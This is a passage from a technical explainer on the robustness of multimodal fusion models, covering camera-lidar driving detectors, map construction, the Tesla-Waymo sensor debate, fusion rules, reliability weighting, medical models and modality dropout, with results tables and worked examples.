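| Motion blur | Both | 84% |
| 70% to 90% of lidar points removed at random | Lidar | 88% |
| Camera frames missing | Cameras | 95% |
| Darkness | Cameras | 96% |
| Overexposure | Cameras | 97% |

The three faults that affect only the cameras do the least damage. The two lidar faults show that which points are lost can matter more than how many. Even with 90% of the points missing at random, some remain in every direction, whereas removing beams leaves wide gaps between rows. But the ranking depends on how severe the researchers made each fault, and there is no common scale for comparing a dark picture with a missing laser beam.

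CMT, which was trained with modality dropout, kept the most of its clean score, 86.5% on average. DeepInteraction kept the least, 79.5% on average and only 58% in fog. It mixes features from the two sensors early and gives them equal importance, which Beemelmanns and colleagues argue lets noise from either sensor spread. But the five detectors differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show which design choice is responsible. Like *MuteBench*, MultiCorrupt lacks single-sensor baselines, so part of each drop could just be the loss of the benefit from adding a second sensor.

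### Drawing the road

A car also needs to know where the lanes are. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested models that draw lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road boundaries. Cameras matter more for this task, probably because lane paint has colour but no height.

The paper states that losing the cameras cut the accuracy of two fusion models, MapTR and HIMap, by 40.0% and 68.9%, but only the MapTR figure is safe to use. MapTR's mAP fell by 40.0 percentage points, from 62.5 to 22.5, which is a relative drop of 64%. For HIMap, the paper's results table gives 74.3 with both sensors and 50.7 without cameras, a drop of 23.6 points. That row may also be wrong, because its three component scores average 54.0 rather than 50.7, and HIMap scored only 28.3 when it lost some of its cameras, so it should not do better after losing all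 of them. A drop of 68.9 points would fit the other results better.

The results for MapTR include each sensor alone, and they show both rescue and harm:

| Fault | Both sensors | Faulty sensor alone | Healthy sensor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several cameras missing | 39.1 | 15.0 | 33.4 (lidar) |
| Camera frames missing | 36.3 | 14.2 | 33.4 (lidar) |
| All cameras missing | 22.5 | – | 33.4 (lidar) |
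| Incomplete lidar echoes | 55.1 | 32.3 | 50.3 (cameras) |
| Interference between lidars | 41.5 | 16.3 | 50.3 (cameras) |
| Lidar with fewer beams | 39.6 | 6.4 | 50.3 (cameras) |
| All but one lidar point missing | 20.4 | – | 50.3 (cameras) |

Wherever the faulty sensor still delivers some data, adding the second sensor raises the score above what the faulty one would achieve alone. With fewer laser beams, for example, a car with both cameras and lidar scores 39.6, while one with only lidar would score 6.4. But in four of the seven rows, the combined model does worse than the healthy sensor would alone. In three of those four, the damaged sensor is the lidar, so a car would have done better with only its cameras.

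These comparisons also depend on the lidar-only baseline, which scores 33.4 using a single scan. A lidar-only model that combines several scans scores 55.6 on clean data, higher than the fusion model scores with any of the three camera faults.

Hao and colleagues also damaged both sensors at once, in six combinations. In all six, MapTR scored higher using both damaged sensors than using either one alone. For example, with missing cameras and lidar interference, it scored 22.7 using both sensors, 15.0 using only the cameras and 16.3 using only the lidar.

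### How much of the loss have newer designs removed?

Fusion models from 2025 and 2026 work nearly as well without the cameras, at least in simulation, and still work, though less well, without the lidar. *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) changes BEVFusion so that it averages the camera and lidar bird's-eye-view maps when both are available and otherwise passes on the one it has. It trains the shared layers on a mixture of examples, some with both sensors, some with lidar only and some with cameras only.

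*MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) uses a more complex detector that estimates how reliable each sensor is in each part of the map and tracks the scene over eight frames. The paper reports how much of the detector's score remains after each loss, and the table shows these figures converted to detection scores.

| Detector | Both sensors | Cameras lost | Lidar lost |
|---|---|---|---|
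| BEVFusion, as retrained for comparison | 70.3 | 53.6 | 10.7 |
| UniBEV, an earlier robust design | 68.5 | 65.3 | 42.4 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 69.7 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| MambaFusion | 77.9 | 68.5 | 62.1 |

SB-BEVFusion removes practically all of the loss when the cameras fail, but only about a quarter of it when the lidar fails. MambaFusion loses 15.8 points without lidar, compared with 59.6 for BEVFusion, so it avoids nearly three quarters of BEVFusion's loss. It scores 62.1 on cameras alone, higher than any camera-only detector in RoboBEV, though those are older models. There is no single-sensor version of MambaFusion for comparison, so it could still score lower than the same design trained on one sensor.

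The progress with missing cameras may also be smaller than it looks in the table, because the baseline there is low. BEVFusion scores 53.6 without cameras in the table, but it scored 68.0 with black images in RoboBEV. The two studies trained it and simulated the loss of cameras differently. SB-BEVFusion scores less than two points above the RoboBEV figure.

Progress is slower when a sensor still works but delivers bad data. On five of MultiCorrupt's faults, BEVFusion kept 74.9% of its clean score and SB-BEVFusion kept only slightly more, 76.8%. Narayanan and colleagues tested 20 kinds of fault on another benchmark, which is also called nuScenes-C but is separate from RoboBEV's dataset of that name. BEVFusion's mAP fell by 7.1 points on average and MambaFusion's by 6.4. MambaFusion still scored higher under faults, at 68.5 against 61.4, mainly because its clean score was higher.

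Results for bad weather from the same benchmark are more varied. Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026), in *SARFusion*, describe a detector with a camera branch, a lidar branch and a combined branch. For each possible object, a small network chooses a branch based on the weather and the data around that object. These are mAP scores:

| Detector | Clear | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
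| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 34.7 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 34.7 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |
| RoboFusion (2024) | 69.9 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| MambaFusion (2026) | 74.9 | 65.2 | 69.3 | 66.5 | 68.0 |
| SARFusion (2026) | 71.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 68.3 |

Fog lowers BEVFusion's score by 14.4 points but lowers the newer SARFusion's by only 1.9. In snow, SARFusion loses slightly more than BEVFusion (6.3 points against 5.7), MambaFusion loses 9.7, and the older RoboFusion has the highest score. When snow degrades both sensors, the model may have no reliable one to switch to.

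SARFusion depends on choosing a branch well. When Zhao and colleagues gave the detector three branches but no way to choose among them, its mAP on clean data fell from 70.7 to 52.4.

The map-drawing models have improved by similar amounts. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (Hao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added a new fusion module, modality dropout and training on altered data to MapTR and HIMap. Across 13 faults, MapTR kept 79.1% of its clean accuracy, up from 69.5%, and HIMap kept 82.0%, up from 67.7%. The relative loss fell by about 31% for MapTR and 44% for HIMap, and both models also became more accurate on clean data.

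Nearly all of the improvement came from faults involving missing cameras or frames. In snow, MapTR kept only 24% of its accuracy, up from 20%, and HIMap kept 30%, up from 24%. Spatial misalignment became slightly more damaging for both models. These percentages are not comparable with the 2024 results, because the same two models lost far less accuracy from faults of the same name in the later study.

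MambaFusion partly corrects misalignment with a module that estimates how far the two maps have shifted and realigns them. The module reduced the loss in detection score from 5.3 points to 3.2 when the cameras were turned by one degree and shifted by 10 centimetres. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) takes a related approach, repairing a damaged sensor's features before an otherwise unchanged detector combines them with those from other sensors.

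Detectors still depend on lidar. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that every detector tested lost more accuracy from damaged lidar than from damaged cameras.

### The dispute between Tesla and Waymo

Tesla's cars drive mainly by camera, while those of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, use cameras, lidar and radar. In August 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued on X that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because their readings can conflict with the cameras' and the car then has to resolve the conflict. He said this was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways, and that Tesla had turned off its radars to improve safety. In 2026, Tesla's head of AI added that cameras already provide enough information for driving. A co-chief executive of Waymo replied in August 2026 that the sensors complement each other and that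 weak sensing limits how safe a car can become.

The problem Musk describes is real. In RoboBEV, a detector with clean lidar and dark cameras did worse than lidar alone, and MapTR did worse with a damaged lidar than with cameras alone. This happens when a model keeps relying on an input that has deteriorated, as in the example with two sensors and a fixed average.

But the argument doesn't show that extra sensors make cars less safe overall. BEVFusion still outperformed lidar alone under most camera faults, and newer detectors are better at ignoring a sensor that has failed. Removing a sensor removes the disagreement without correcting the error behind it. If glare hides a lorry from the cameras, a car without lidar still hasn't detected the lorry, whereas a car with lidar has a sign that something is wrong and can slow down while the conflict is unresolved.

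The claim that cameras carry enough information is harder to test. On clean nuScenes data, BEVFusion scores 41.2 with cameras alone and 71.4 with cameras and lidar, but the dataset favours lidar in several ways. The score is higher for precise distances, which lidar measures, and the evaluation excludes objects that no lidar or radar point has hit. The training set has only 700 short scenes, while Tesla can draw on video from millions of cars. A car may also drive safely without placing every object to within a few centimetres.

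Waymo is right in principle that sensors set a ceiling on performance, since no amount of training can recover something that no sensor recorded. Whether cameras alone record enough for safe driving is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a sunny afternoon and a foggy night. There is good evidence that the sensors complement each other. According to Narayanan and colleagues, adding cameras to BEVFusion's lidar raised mAP by 1.4 points for objects within 20 metres, 4.2 points between 20 and 30 metres, and 7.3 points beyond that, where lidar points are sparse.

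Waymo's cars do drive on highways, contrary to Musk's example. They were already carrying employees on freeways without a human driver when he made the claim, and in November 2025 Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars still had cameras, lidar and radar, so disagreement between sensors did not prevent highway driving. This does not prove that lidar and radar made those rides safer than they would have been with cameras alone.

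### Why crash rates cannot settle it

A difference in crash rates between the two companies' cars may not be due to their sensors, because the companies also use different software, training data, maps and vehicles, and they drive in different places. Tesla's customers supervise the car and can take over before a crash, while most Waymo rides have nobody at the wheel. The companies may also define crashes differently, with definitions ranging from any contact to only collisions that set off an airbag.

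The choice of roads alone can produce a large difference. Suppose two companies are equally safe, with 2 crashes per million miles in cities and 0.5 on highways. If the first drives 90% of its miles in cities and the second drives 30%, their overall rates are

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1.85 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.95$$

crashes per million miles. The second company looks almost twice as safe, although its cars are no safer on either kind of road. Analysts can adjust for road type, but they would also need to adjust for weather, time of day, traffic and human supervision, and companies do not publish all of this in comparable form.

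Even a perfect adjustment would compare two whole systems rather than their sensors alone. A lower crash rate for Waymo could come from lidar, better planning software or more cautious driving, while a lower rate for Tesla could come from its larger supply of training data. The most serious crashes are also too rare for a quick comparison. Human drivers in the United States have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles, so a company needs several hundred million miles before its count of deaths is informative.

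To isolate the effect of lidar, a company would have to build two versions of the same system, with and without lidar, and train and tune both equally well. It could then assign them at random to the same roads and conditions. Replaying recorded drives through both versions would be cheaper and safer, and would show which objects each one missed. But events in a recording don't change with what the car does, so the replay would not show whether a missed object would have led to a crash.

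## Which ways of combining inputs limit the damage from a bad one?

How far a fault spreads depends largely on the rule that combines the inputs, as the early driving detectors that failed without lidar showed. It also depends on whether that rule can adapt when an input gets worse.

### How one bad reading spreads

For example, a late-fusion model might use three inputs to choose between two possible answers. Each healthy input gives the right answer a probability of 80%, but one input fails and gives the right answer a probability of 1%. The model can average the three probabilities, or it can multiply them for each answer and rescale the two products to add up to 100%.

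| Probability of the right answer | All inputs healthy | One input faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 80% | 54% |
| Rescaled product | 98% | 14% |

With the fault, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0064 for the right answer and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.0396 for the wrong one, so it picks the wrong answer. A factor near zero makes the product near zero whatever the other inputs are, while one input can move an average of three by a third at most. But if the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the inputs err independently and their probabilities are accurate, the product is the correct rule and the average understates the strength of the combined evidence. Averaging also protects against a faulty input only while the healthy inputs outweigh it. With one healthy input and one faulty one, the average for the right answer is 40.5%, so averaging also picks the wrong answer.

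Many networks combine predictions by averaging logits, the raw scores that a network converts to probabilities, rather than the probabilities themselves. This picks the same answer as multiplying the probabilities, so one extreme score can still override the rest. Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, train separate networks on each input and average their logits, which they found more accurate than averaging probabilities. On clean data, these ensembles beat late-fusion networks of the same size, probably because separate training avoids competition between the inputs. A very weak input still lowered the accuracy of small ensembles. In one test with a large imbalance between inputs, two networks did best when both used the stronger input, and mixing inputs helped only with four or more networks.

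Most multimodal networks combine features rather than finished predictions. Concatenation puts the features side by side and feeds them to a shared layer, which multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds up the results. This sum doesn't limit how much any one feature can contribute, so a feature at ten times its normal size adds ten times its normal amount.

Tensor fusion multiplies every feature of one input by every feature of the other, which lets a model respond to combinations such as a smile with a sarcastic tone. It usually adds a constant 1 to each input's features first, so that each feature also appears by itself. With 32 features per input, this gives 33 × 33 = 1,089 products. If one input fails, only 33 products (3%) are unaffected, whereas concatenation leaves half of its 64 features unaffected.

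In cross-attention, each feature of one input receives a weighted mix of features from the other. The weights add up to 1 and depend on how well the features match. Suppose one lidar feature has match scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 with four image patches. The first patch gets 71% of the weight. If glare raises the second patch's score to 4, that patch gets 85% and the useful first patch only 12%. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, identify this as the weakness of cross-attention in driving models: the weights depend on the content of the features, not on the condition of the sensor, so damage in one region spreads into the combined features.

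A gate multiplies an input's features by a number between 0 and 1 before the model combines them. A gate of 0.05 shrinks a faulty feature from 10 to 0.5. But most gates are computed from the same damaged features, so their values may be wrong too.

Routing, the method behind mixture-of-experts models, goes further and sends each case to only one or a few experts. If the router picks an expert that does not use the faulty input, the fault has no effect. If it picks the wrong expert, no other input reduces the error. MoME, a driving detector, routes each possible object to a camera expert, a lidar expert or a joint one. In the tests in *Repair Before You Fuse*, MoME still had an mAP of 42.4 with no lidar, where TransFusion scored 0. But false lidar returns from crosstalk cut MoME's mAP from 71.2 to 10.8. The paper does not identify the cause, which may not be the router. BEVFusion's published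 scores for the same kind of fault fall only from 68.5 to 67.3, though they average five severity levels and MoME's figure is for one. In *MuteBench*, mixture-of-experts models also tended to lose the most performance when channels were missing.

### Where in the network to combine the inputs

Two studies give conflicting advice on how early to combine inputs. In *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Barnum, Talukder and Yue (2020) had networks identify a digit from a handwritten image and a spoken recording. One version combined the inputs in the first layer, another in the second, and a third just before the final classification layers. They trained all three on images and sound with added white noise, then tested them at many combinations of noise levels. First-layer fusion always matched or beat fusion just before classification. It also beat second-layer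 fusion, except when the sound was far noisier than in training.

In the other study, *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022) found that the best way to combine inputs depends on the dataset. They trained ViLT, a transformer for images and text, on complete pairs and then removed the text from 70% of the test cases. A transformer can skip the missing text, but concatenation and tensor fusion need something in its place. The scores are F1 for film genres, accuracy for food and AUROC for memes.

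| Dataset | Early fusion, complete | Early fusion, text missing | Late fusion, complete | Late fusion, text missing | Image-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb (film genres) | 55.3 | 31.2 | 54.9 | 31.0 | 35.0 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 91.9 | 65.9 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 71.5 |
| Hateful Memes | 70.2 | 60.2 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 56.3 |

When text is missing from 70% of cases, early fusion scores higher on memes, late fusion scores higher on food, and the difference on film genres is negligible. Late fusion's score drops less on all three datasets, by a margin of 0.2 points on film genres and 3.3 points on both memes and food. Early fusion still scores higher on memes because it is 5.7 points ahead when no text is missing. On film genres and food, both designs do worse than a model trained only on images, even though they still have the text in the other 30% of cases.

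The two studies tested different kinds of bad input. A noisy recording still contains part of the spoken digit, and a network that joins the inputs early can use the image to interpret it, whereas missing text leaves nothing to interpret. The digit networks were also trained with noise, while ViLT was trained only on complete pairs. Either a clean image or a clean recording is enough to identify a digit, but in the film and food datasets the text reveals much more about the correct label than the image does. Early fusion may therefore suit noise that can be reproduced in training, and late fusion may suit the complete loss of an input. This is only a plausible reading, because neither study varied these factors one at a time.

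### Weighting inputs by their reliability

A Gaussian product of experts brings the re-weighting from the two-sensor example into a network. Each input $m$ supplies an estimate $\mu_m$ with a precision $\tau_m$, which is 1 divided by its variance. Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, add a reliability weight $r_m$ between 0 and 1:

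$$\tau = \tau_0 + \sum_m r_m \tau_m, \qquad \mu = \frac{\tau_0\mu_0 + \sum_m r_m \tau_m \mu_m}{\tau}$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\tau_0$ describe the estimate before any input arrives. Setting every $r_m$ to 1 gives the standard rule.

Suppose the starting estimate is 0 with a precision of 1. A healthy sensor reports 1 and a faulty one reports 5, each with a precision of 4. The standard rule gives $(4 + 20)/9 = 2.67$. Multiplying the faulty sensor's precision by a reliability weight of 0.1 gives $(4 + 2)/5.4 = 1.11$, which is closer to the 0.8 that the healthy sensor would give alone. A missing input drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, so the model needs no placeholder for it.

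The rule multiplies probability curves, so a faulty input with a high stated precision dominates the result, as it would in any such product. Movellan and Mineiro's robustified rule reduces this effect by re-estimating the noise, but neural networks more often learn a weight for each example.

*Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, now mainly of historical interest, gave a condition under which such weights help. It considers late fusion, where the model multiplies each input's prediction by its weight and adds the results. The theorem requires that each input's weight have the same average as in fixed fusion and not correlate positively with that input's loss, the size of the error from that input alone.

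Suppose an input has a loss of 0.2 on clear cases and 1.8 on equally common noisy ones. With a fixed weight of 0.5, it contributes an average loss of 0.5. Weights of 0.8 on clear cases and 0.2 on noisy ones have the same average but reduce the contribution to 0.26. Swapping the two weights raises it to 0.74. Variable weights can therefore do more harm than fixed ones if they are larger when the input is noisy. The theorem compares only upper limits on the two errors, and a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller error.

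The paper's method bases its weights on an energy score, which uses the size of an input's logits to estimate how familiar the input is. It also uses the training history, on the grounds that networks tend to learn clear examples before noisy ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the "noisy" columns, half of the inputs have noise.

| | Food-101, clean | Food-101, noisy | MVSA, clean | MVSA, noisy | NYU Depth V2, clean | NYU Depth V2, noisy |
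|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single input | 86.5 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 69.5 | 63.3 | 53.1 |
| Concatenation | 88.2 | 61.1 | 65.6 | 50.7 | 70.3 | 60.0 |
| Late fusion, fixed weights | 90.7 | 68.5 | 76.9 | 63.5 | 69.1 | 59.6 |
| Late fusion, learned weights | 92.9 | 76.0 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 70.1 | 61.6 |

On MVSA, where the task is to classify the sentiment of social media posts, fixed late fusion scores six points below text alone under noise, even though the text is noisy too. Learned weights beat the best single input in every column, but part of their advantage over fixed fusion comes from other parts of the method. With heavier noise on NYU Depth V2, a set of indoor scenes, fixed late fusion scored 52.0, the full method 55.8, and a version without the uncertainty-based weights 55.4.

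*Multimodal Negative Learning* reports a 2025 comparison that is less favourable to the learned weights. On NYU Depth V2 with noise, fixed late fusion scored 64.4 and the same learned weights scored 64.1. On Crema-D, the set of acted emotions, both scored 64.3. The paper's figures for Food-101 and MVSA match the 2023 ones almost exactly, so they are probably not from a new test.

The method in the 2025 paper is designed to strengthen the weaker input instead. During training, the stronger input's classifier teaches the weaker input's classifier which answers to rule out, without pushing it to choose the same answer. The table shows accuracy on noisy data, averaged over the four datasets. PDF is a second method with learned weights.

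| Fusion | Before | After strengthening the weaker input | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 65.1 | 71.6 | 6.5 |
| Learned weights (2023 method) | 69.6 | 70.5 | 0.9 |
| Learned weights (PDF) | 70.3 | 71.2 | 0.9 |

According to the paper, strengthening the weaker classifier helps variable weights less because they keep reducing that classifier's influence, and so reduce the benefit of improving it. Fixed weights also had more room to improve on two of the datasets. But on NYU Depth V2 and Crema-D, where fixed weights started level with the 2023 method, they still gained about twice as much. An engineer who can improve the weaker classifier may therefore not need variable weights, at least for this kind of noise.

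### Missing and corrupted medical inputs

Palo and colleagues tested their reliability weights on two hospital tasks. One used a chest X-ray, an ECG and laboratory values to detect an enlarged heart. The other used X-rays, clinical text, structured records and measurements over time to predict death within 48 hours. They removed inputs in every combination that left at least one. In separate tests, they corrupted one input at a time, at three levels of severity. No model had trained on these corruptions. The scores are AUROC, averaged over five training runs.

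| Model | Heart, complete | Heart, missing | Heart, corrupted | Death, complete | Death, missing | Death, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single input | 71.3 | – | – | 79.3 | – | – |
| Early fusion | 72.9 | 67.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 | 75.4 | 84.7 |
| Standard product of experts | 72.1 | 66.8 | 72.2 | 85.0 | 74.9 | 83.7 |
| Flex-MoE (expert routing) | 75.7 | 69.3 | 75.0 | 86.9 | 78.3 | 85.9 |
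| With reliability weights | 75.8 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 86.9 | 79.8 | 85.6 |

When the inputs were complete, averaging the predictions did worse than early fusion, scoring 70.5 on the heart task and 83.0 on the mortality task.

The new model's clearest advantage is in predicting deaths when inputs are missing. It leads Flex-MoE there by 1.6 points, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.9 that reflects differences between training runs but not between groups of patients. With only one of the four inputs left, the new model averages 74.3, about the same as the 74.1 average of four models trained separately on those single inputs. Flex-MoE scores about 2.5 points lower than the single-input models.

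Most of this robustness comes from training on incomplete cases. On validation data for the mortality task, that training raised the score of the product of experts with missing inputs from 78.6 to 81.2. Reliability weights raised it further, to 82.5, but only together with another training term that keeps predictions from incomplete inputs close to those from complete ones. On the heart task, the weights added 0.1 points.

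Only 2.7% of the cases in the mortality data are deaths, so a model can raise many false alarms and still have a high AUROC. Average precision counts false alarms more heavily, and Flex-MoE scored higher on it both with complete inputs (29.4 against 24.3) and with missing ones (17.0 against 16.1).

### When a network is confident in a bad input

The main objection to learned reliability is that a fault can distort the reliability estimate along with the prediction. Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers, and the gap between their logits is proportional to the size of some feature. A gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73%. If a fault makes the feature ten times larger, the gap becomes 10 and the confidence rises to 99.995%. An energy score has the same flaw, because larger logits make an input look more familiar.

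Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, found a related problem in three multimodal classifiers, which in many test cases became more confident when an input was removed. The input responsible varied from case to case, so giving one input less weight everywhere would have made some cases worse. Instead, they add a training penalty equal to any such rise in confidence. For example, if confidence is 70% with both inputs and 90% after removing one, the penalty is 0.2.

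This penalty is based on the principle that confidence should never rise when an input is removed, which is too strict for individual cases. Suppose the sound makes it 90% likely that a speaker said "one", but a lip reader who is right 80% of the time reports "two". The correct confidence in "one" is then 69%, and removing the video should raise it back to 90%. This happens in 26% of cases in the example, even with an ideal predictor. More information cannot lower an ideal predictor's *average* confidence, but it can lower its confidence in a particular case. Such a drop is a useful sign that two inputs disagree, and a strong penalty could train a model to stay confident when its inputs conflict.

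The objection still applies to current methods. In one of Palo and colleagues' heart models, the reliability weight for laboratory values fell as it should, from 0.37 to 0.11, as the researchers replaced the values with random numbers. The weight for the ECG fell from 0.45 to 0.36 under moderate noise but rose to 0.51 under severe noise. The model's estimated uncertainty for the ECG also fell, so the ECG's effective precision almost doubled when the noise was severe.

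Severe ECG noise did limited damage, though. Averaged over five training runs, it lowered the score from 75.8 to 74.5, still above the 72.8 that the model reaches with no ECG. The noisy signal evidently kept some useful information. The laboratory values are a weaker test of how much good weights help, because replacing all of those values with random numbers did not lower the score.

Part of the difficulty is that the model is never trained to recognize damaged inputs. Training adjusts the weights only to improve predictions, which depend on $r_m$ and $\tau_m$ only through their product $r_m\tau_m$. A reliability of 0.5 with a precision of 4 has the same effect as a reliability of 1 with a precision of 2, so training gives $r_m$ no fixed meaning as a measure of quality.

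### Learning reliability from known damage

Tao and colleagues instead train on damage whose extent they know. Their driving model works as follows:

1. A program simulates a fault, such as mud on the lens or a blocked sector of the lidar, and records how badly it damages each part of the input, from 0 to 1.
2. The camera and lidar networks learn to predict an uncertainty for every part. The target for a completely destroyed part is at least 20 times that for the same part when clean.
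3. A gate multiplies the features in each region by $e^{-\eta V}$, where $V$ is the uncertainty there and $\eta$ is a learned positive number, so uncertain regions fade.
4. A second weight divides trust between the two sensors, with a minimum of 15% for each.

The model was tested in a driving simulator on 36 routes, with a fault lasting the whole route. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction.

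| Model | Camera faulty | Lidar faulty | Both faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Equal-weight fusion | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| Cross-attention (TransFuser) | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Variance-guided attention | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Equal-weight fusion did no better than the faulty sensor alone, even though it also had data from a healthy one. Cross-attention scored about twice as high, and the new method scored another 8.5 to 13.7 points above that. The standard deviations are five to seven points over three runs, so the differences between equal-weight fusion and the faulty sensor could be due to chance. There are no scores for the healthy sensor alone, which might have beaten all the fusion models. The new method probably also benefited from being tested on faults from the same catalogue as the training faults, although some were more severe.

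To see which part mattered, the researchers switched the weights off during testing. With both sensors about half damaged, the typical error in the planned path was 1.3 metres without any weights, 0.4 with only the weighting between sensors, and 0.3 with both weighting mechanisms. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of the weights, because the later layers had trained with them switched on.

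The weights respond much better to lidar faults than to camera faults. The lidar's average weight fell from 0.25 to 0.01 with 90% damage to the lidar. The same level of damage to the camera lowered the camera's weight only from 0.50 to 0.38, still above the healthy lidar's 0.34. Wrong colours barely changed the estimated uncertainty, although they may matter less for driving.

### Repairing the features before fusion

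Turning down a damaged input also discards whatever useful information it still contains. The method in *Repair Before You Fuse* (September 2026) tries to recover some of it by adding small repair networks to a finished detector. If $C$ is a set of camera features, the detector receives

$$C' = C + \gamma R(C)$$

where $R$ is the repair network and $\gamma$ sets the size of the correction. The researchers start $\gamma$ at zero, so the detector initially behaves exactly as before. They then train only the repair networks, on simulated faults, to reduce the detector's usual error. A similar network corrects the lidar features. In use, the system needs neither a clean copy of the input nor a label that identifies the fault.

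On KITTI-C, a driving benchmark with 20 kinds of fault, the researchers added the repair to a detector called Focals Conv-F. The scores are average precision for cars:

| Condition | Original detector | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Average over all faults | 73.7 | 77.0 |
| Snow | 34.6 | 54.7 |
| Rain | 42.0 | 62.2 |
| Fog | 45.1 | 60.3 |
| Moving objects | 28.2 | 29.2 |

The repair removes about a quarter of the average loss and adds only 3.5 milliseconds to a processing time of 43.5 milliseconds. Snow, rain and fog account for more than four fifths of the improvement. Repairing only the camera features gives nearly the same score in snow, 54.65, which suggests that bad camera features were ruining detections that the lidar data could still support. RoboFusion, a detector designed for robustness from the start, scores much higher in snow, at 85.3, and averages 81.7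 over all faults.

The benefit was smaller for MoME. The repair raised its mAP on nuScenes from 62.2 to 63.2 on average across 21 faults, but lowered it from 71.2 to 70.7 on clean data. Under lidar crosstalk, mAP rose only from 10.8 to 16.3, so most of the loss from that fault remained. With no lidar points, MoME scored 42.4 without the repair and 42.1 with it, because there was nothing to repair.

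## Does training with inputs removed at random help?

Modality dropout removes whole inputs at random during training to prepare the model to work without them. This usually makes a missing input much less harmful, though how well it works depends on the architecture. It can also lower accuracy when every input is present, and it gives little protection against an input that is present but wrong.

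### How modality dropout works

For each training example, a program decides at random whether the model receives an input or a placeholder, usually zeros. For a speech recogniser with video $v$, the rule is

$$v' = z\,v, \qquad z = 1 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $p$ is the probability of keeping the video. The correct transcript stays the same either way, so on average the training loss is

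$$p \, L(\text{sound and video}) + (1-p)\, L(\text{sound only})$$

and the model has to do well on both terms.

Ordinary dropout switches off individual units inside a network. In *ModDrop*, Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to whole channels in a system that recognises gestures from video of the hands, depth measurements, body posture and, in one version, sound. They first trained a network on each kind of input separately, then joined the networks gradually while dropping channels at random. They worried that a network with limited data would learn false connections between channels, and random dropping discourages features that are useful only in combination with another channel. The system came first among 17 teams in a 2014 gesture recognition contest, although other parts of the design also contributed to its success.

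A program can also drop single video frames by drawing a separate $z$ for each one. The model then trains on videos with gaps, but almost never on an empty video. Chang and colleagues point out that a 15-second clip has about 512 frames in their system. If each frame has a 90% chance of being dropped, the chance of losing all of them is $0.9^{512}$, or about 4 in $10^{24}$. If the program drops only whole videos, the model never trains on a video with gaps.

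Published dropout rates are hard to compare because they can refer to different things. In one study, a rate of 0.15 means a 15% chance that an example loses either its video or its sound, so each is missing in 7.5% of examples. If a program drops each of four inputs independently at a rate of 0.3, 24% of the training examples keep all four.

A model may receive different inputs in use than in training, and modality dropout addresses one part of this problem. McKinzie and colleagues (2023) studied this mismatch for video, sound and text in *Robustness in Multimodal Learning under Train-Test Modality Mismatch*.

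### Should more video ever make a recogniser worse?

Chang and colleagues' 2022 study remains a useful test of modality dropout, even though newer recognisers are more accurate. It calls a model robust to missing video if it meets two conditions:

- Whatever video is available, the model makes no more errors than the audio-only baseline.
- Adding video frames to those already available never increases the model's errors.

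The second condition ranks some of the tests. For example, a clip missing its last quarter contains every frame of the same clip missing its second half, so the model should make no more errors on the longer clip than on the shorter one. The condition doesn't rank a clip missing its first half against one missing its second half, because neither contains all the frames of the other.

The researchers removed whole videos, random frames, frames at regular intervals, and continuous stretches at the start, middle or end. They repeated this at four noise levels and treated two results as equal if either fell within the other's 95% confidence interval.

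The table shows word error rates, in per cent, under the loudest noise. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step, and a conformer is a newer kind that combines attention with convolution. The "dropout" models were trained with the whole video removed from half of the examples. The cascade is an alternative design with a separate path for missing video.

| Recogniser | Training | With video | Without video | Audio-only baseline |
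|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, concatenation | Ordinary | 30.93 | 51.53 | 46.38 |
| | Dropout | 33.41 | 48.13 | 46.38 |
| | Cascade | 33.67 | 46.55 | 46.38 |
| Conformer, concatenation | Ordinary | 24.96 | 35.51 | 33.54 |
| | Dropout | 24.33 | 31.67 | 33.54 |
| | Cascade | 26.12 | 31.08 | 33.54 |
| Conformer, cross-attention | Ordinary | 34.91 | 98.34 | 31.79 |
| | Dropout | 33.11 | 45.43 | 31.79 |
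| | Cascade | 27.89 | 31.56 | 31.79 |
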